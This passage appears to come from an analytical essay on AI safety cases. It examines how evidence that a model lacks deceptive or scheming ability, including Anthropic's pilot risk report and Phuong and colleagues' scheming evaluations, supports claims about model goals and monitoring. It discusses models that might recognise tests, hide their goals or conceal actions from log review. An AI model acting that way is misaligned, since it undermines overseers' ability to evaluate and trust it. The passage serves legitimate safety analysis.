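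Low ability also makes other evidence more trustworthy. A model's good behaviour in propensity tests is more informative if it can't recognise the tests. A log review that finds nothing wrong is also more informative if the model is poor at hiding what it does.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) used inability as one part of a larger case. It claimed that the model was weak at deception in complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals, and it also considered monitoring. Anthropic said it was not highly confident that its tests had brought out the model's full ability to deceive. If the model was better at deception than the tests showed, the evidence about its goals would be weaker too, because the model could have hidden them. The two claims therefore support the case less than two independent claims would.

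Phuong and colleagues claim that a model that fails their tests is "almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm via scheming in real deployment". The tests can support a narrower claim, that the model would probably fail at a long campaign of sabotage where people check most dangerous actions before they take effect. This is still useful, particularly to a company deciding whether to let a model work on its own safety research. A developer can make the claim only while it can still say that the model lacks the abilities tested. Google has stopped short of saying this about Argon, and it now has to show that its safeguards would work against a model that may have those abilities.
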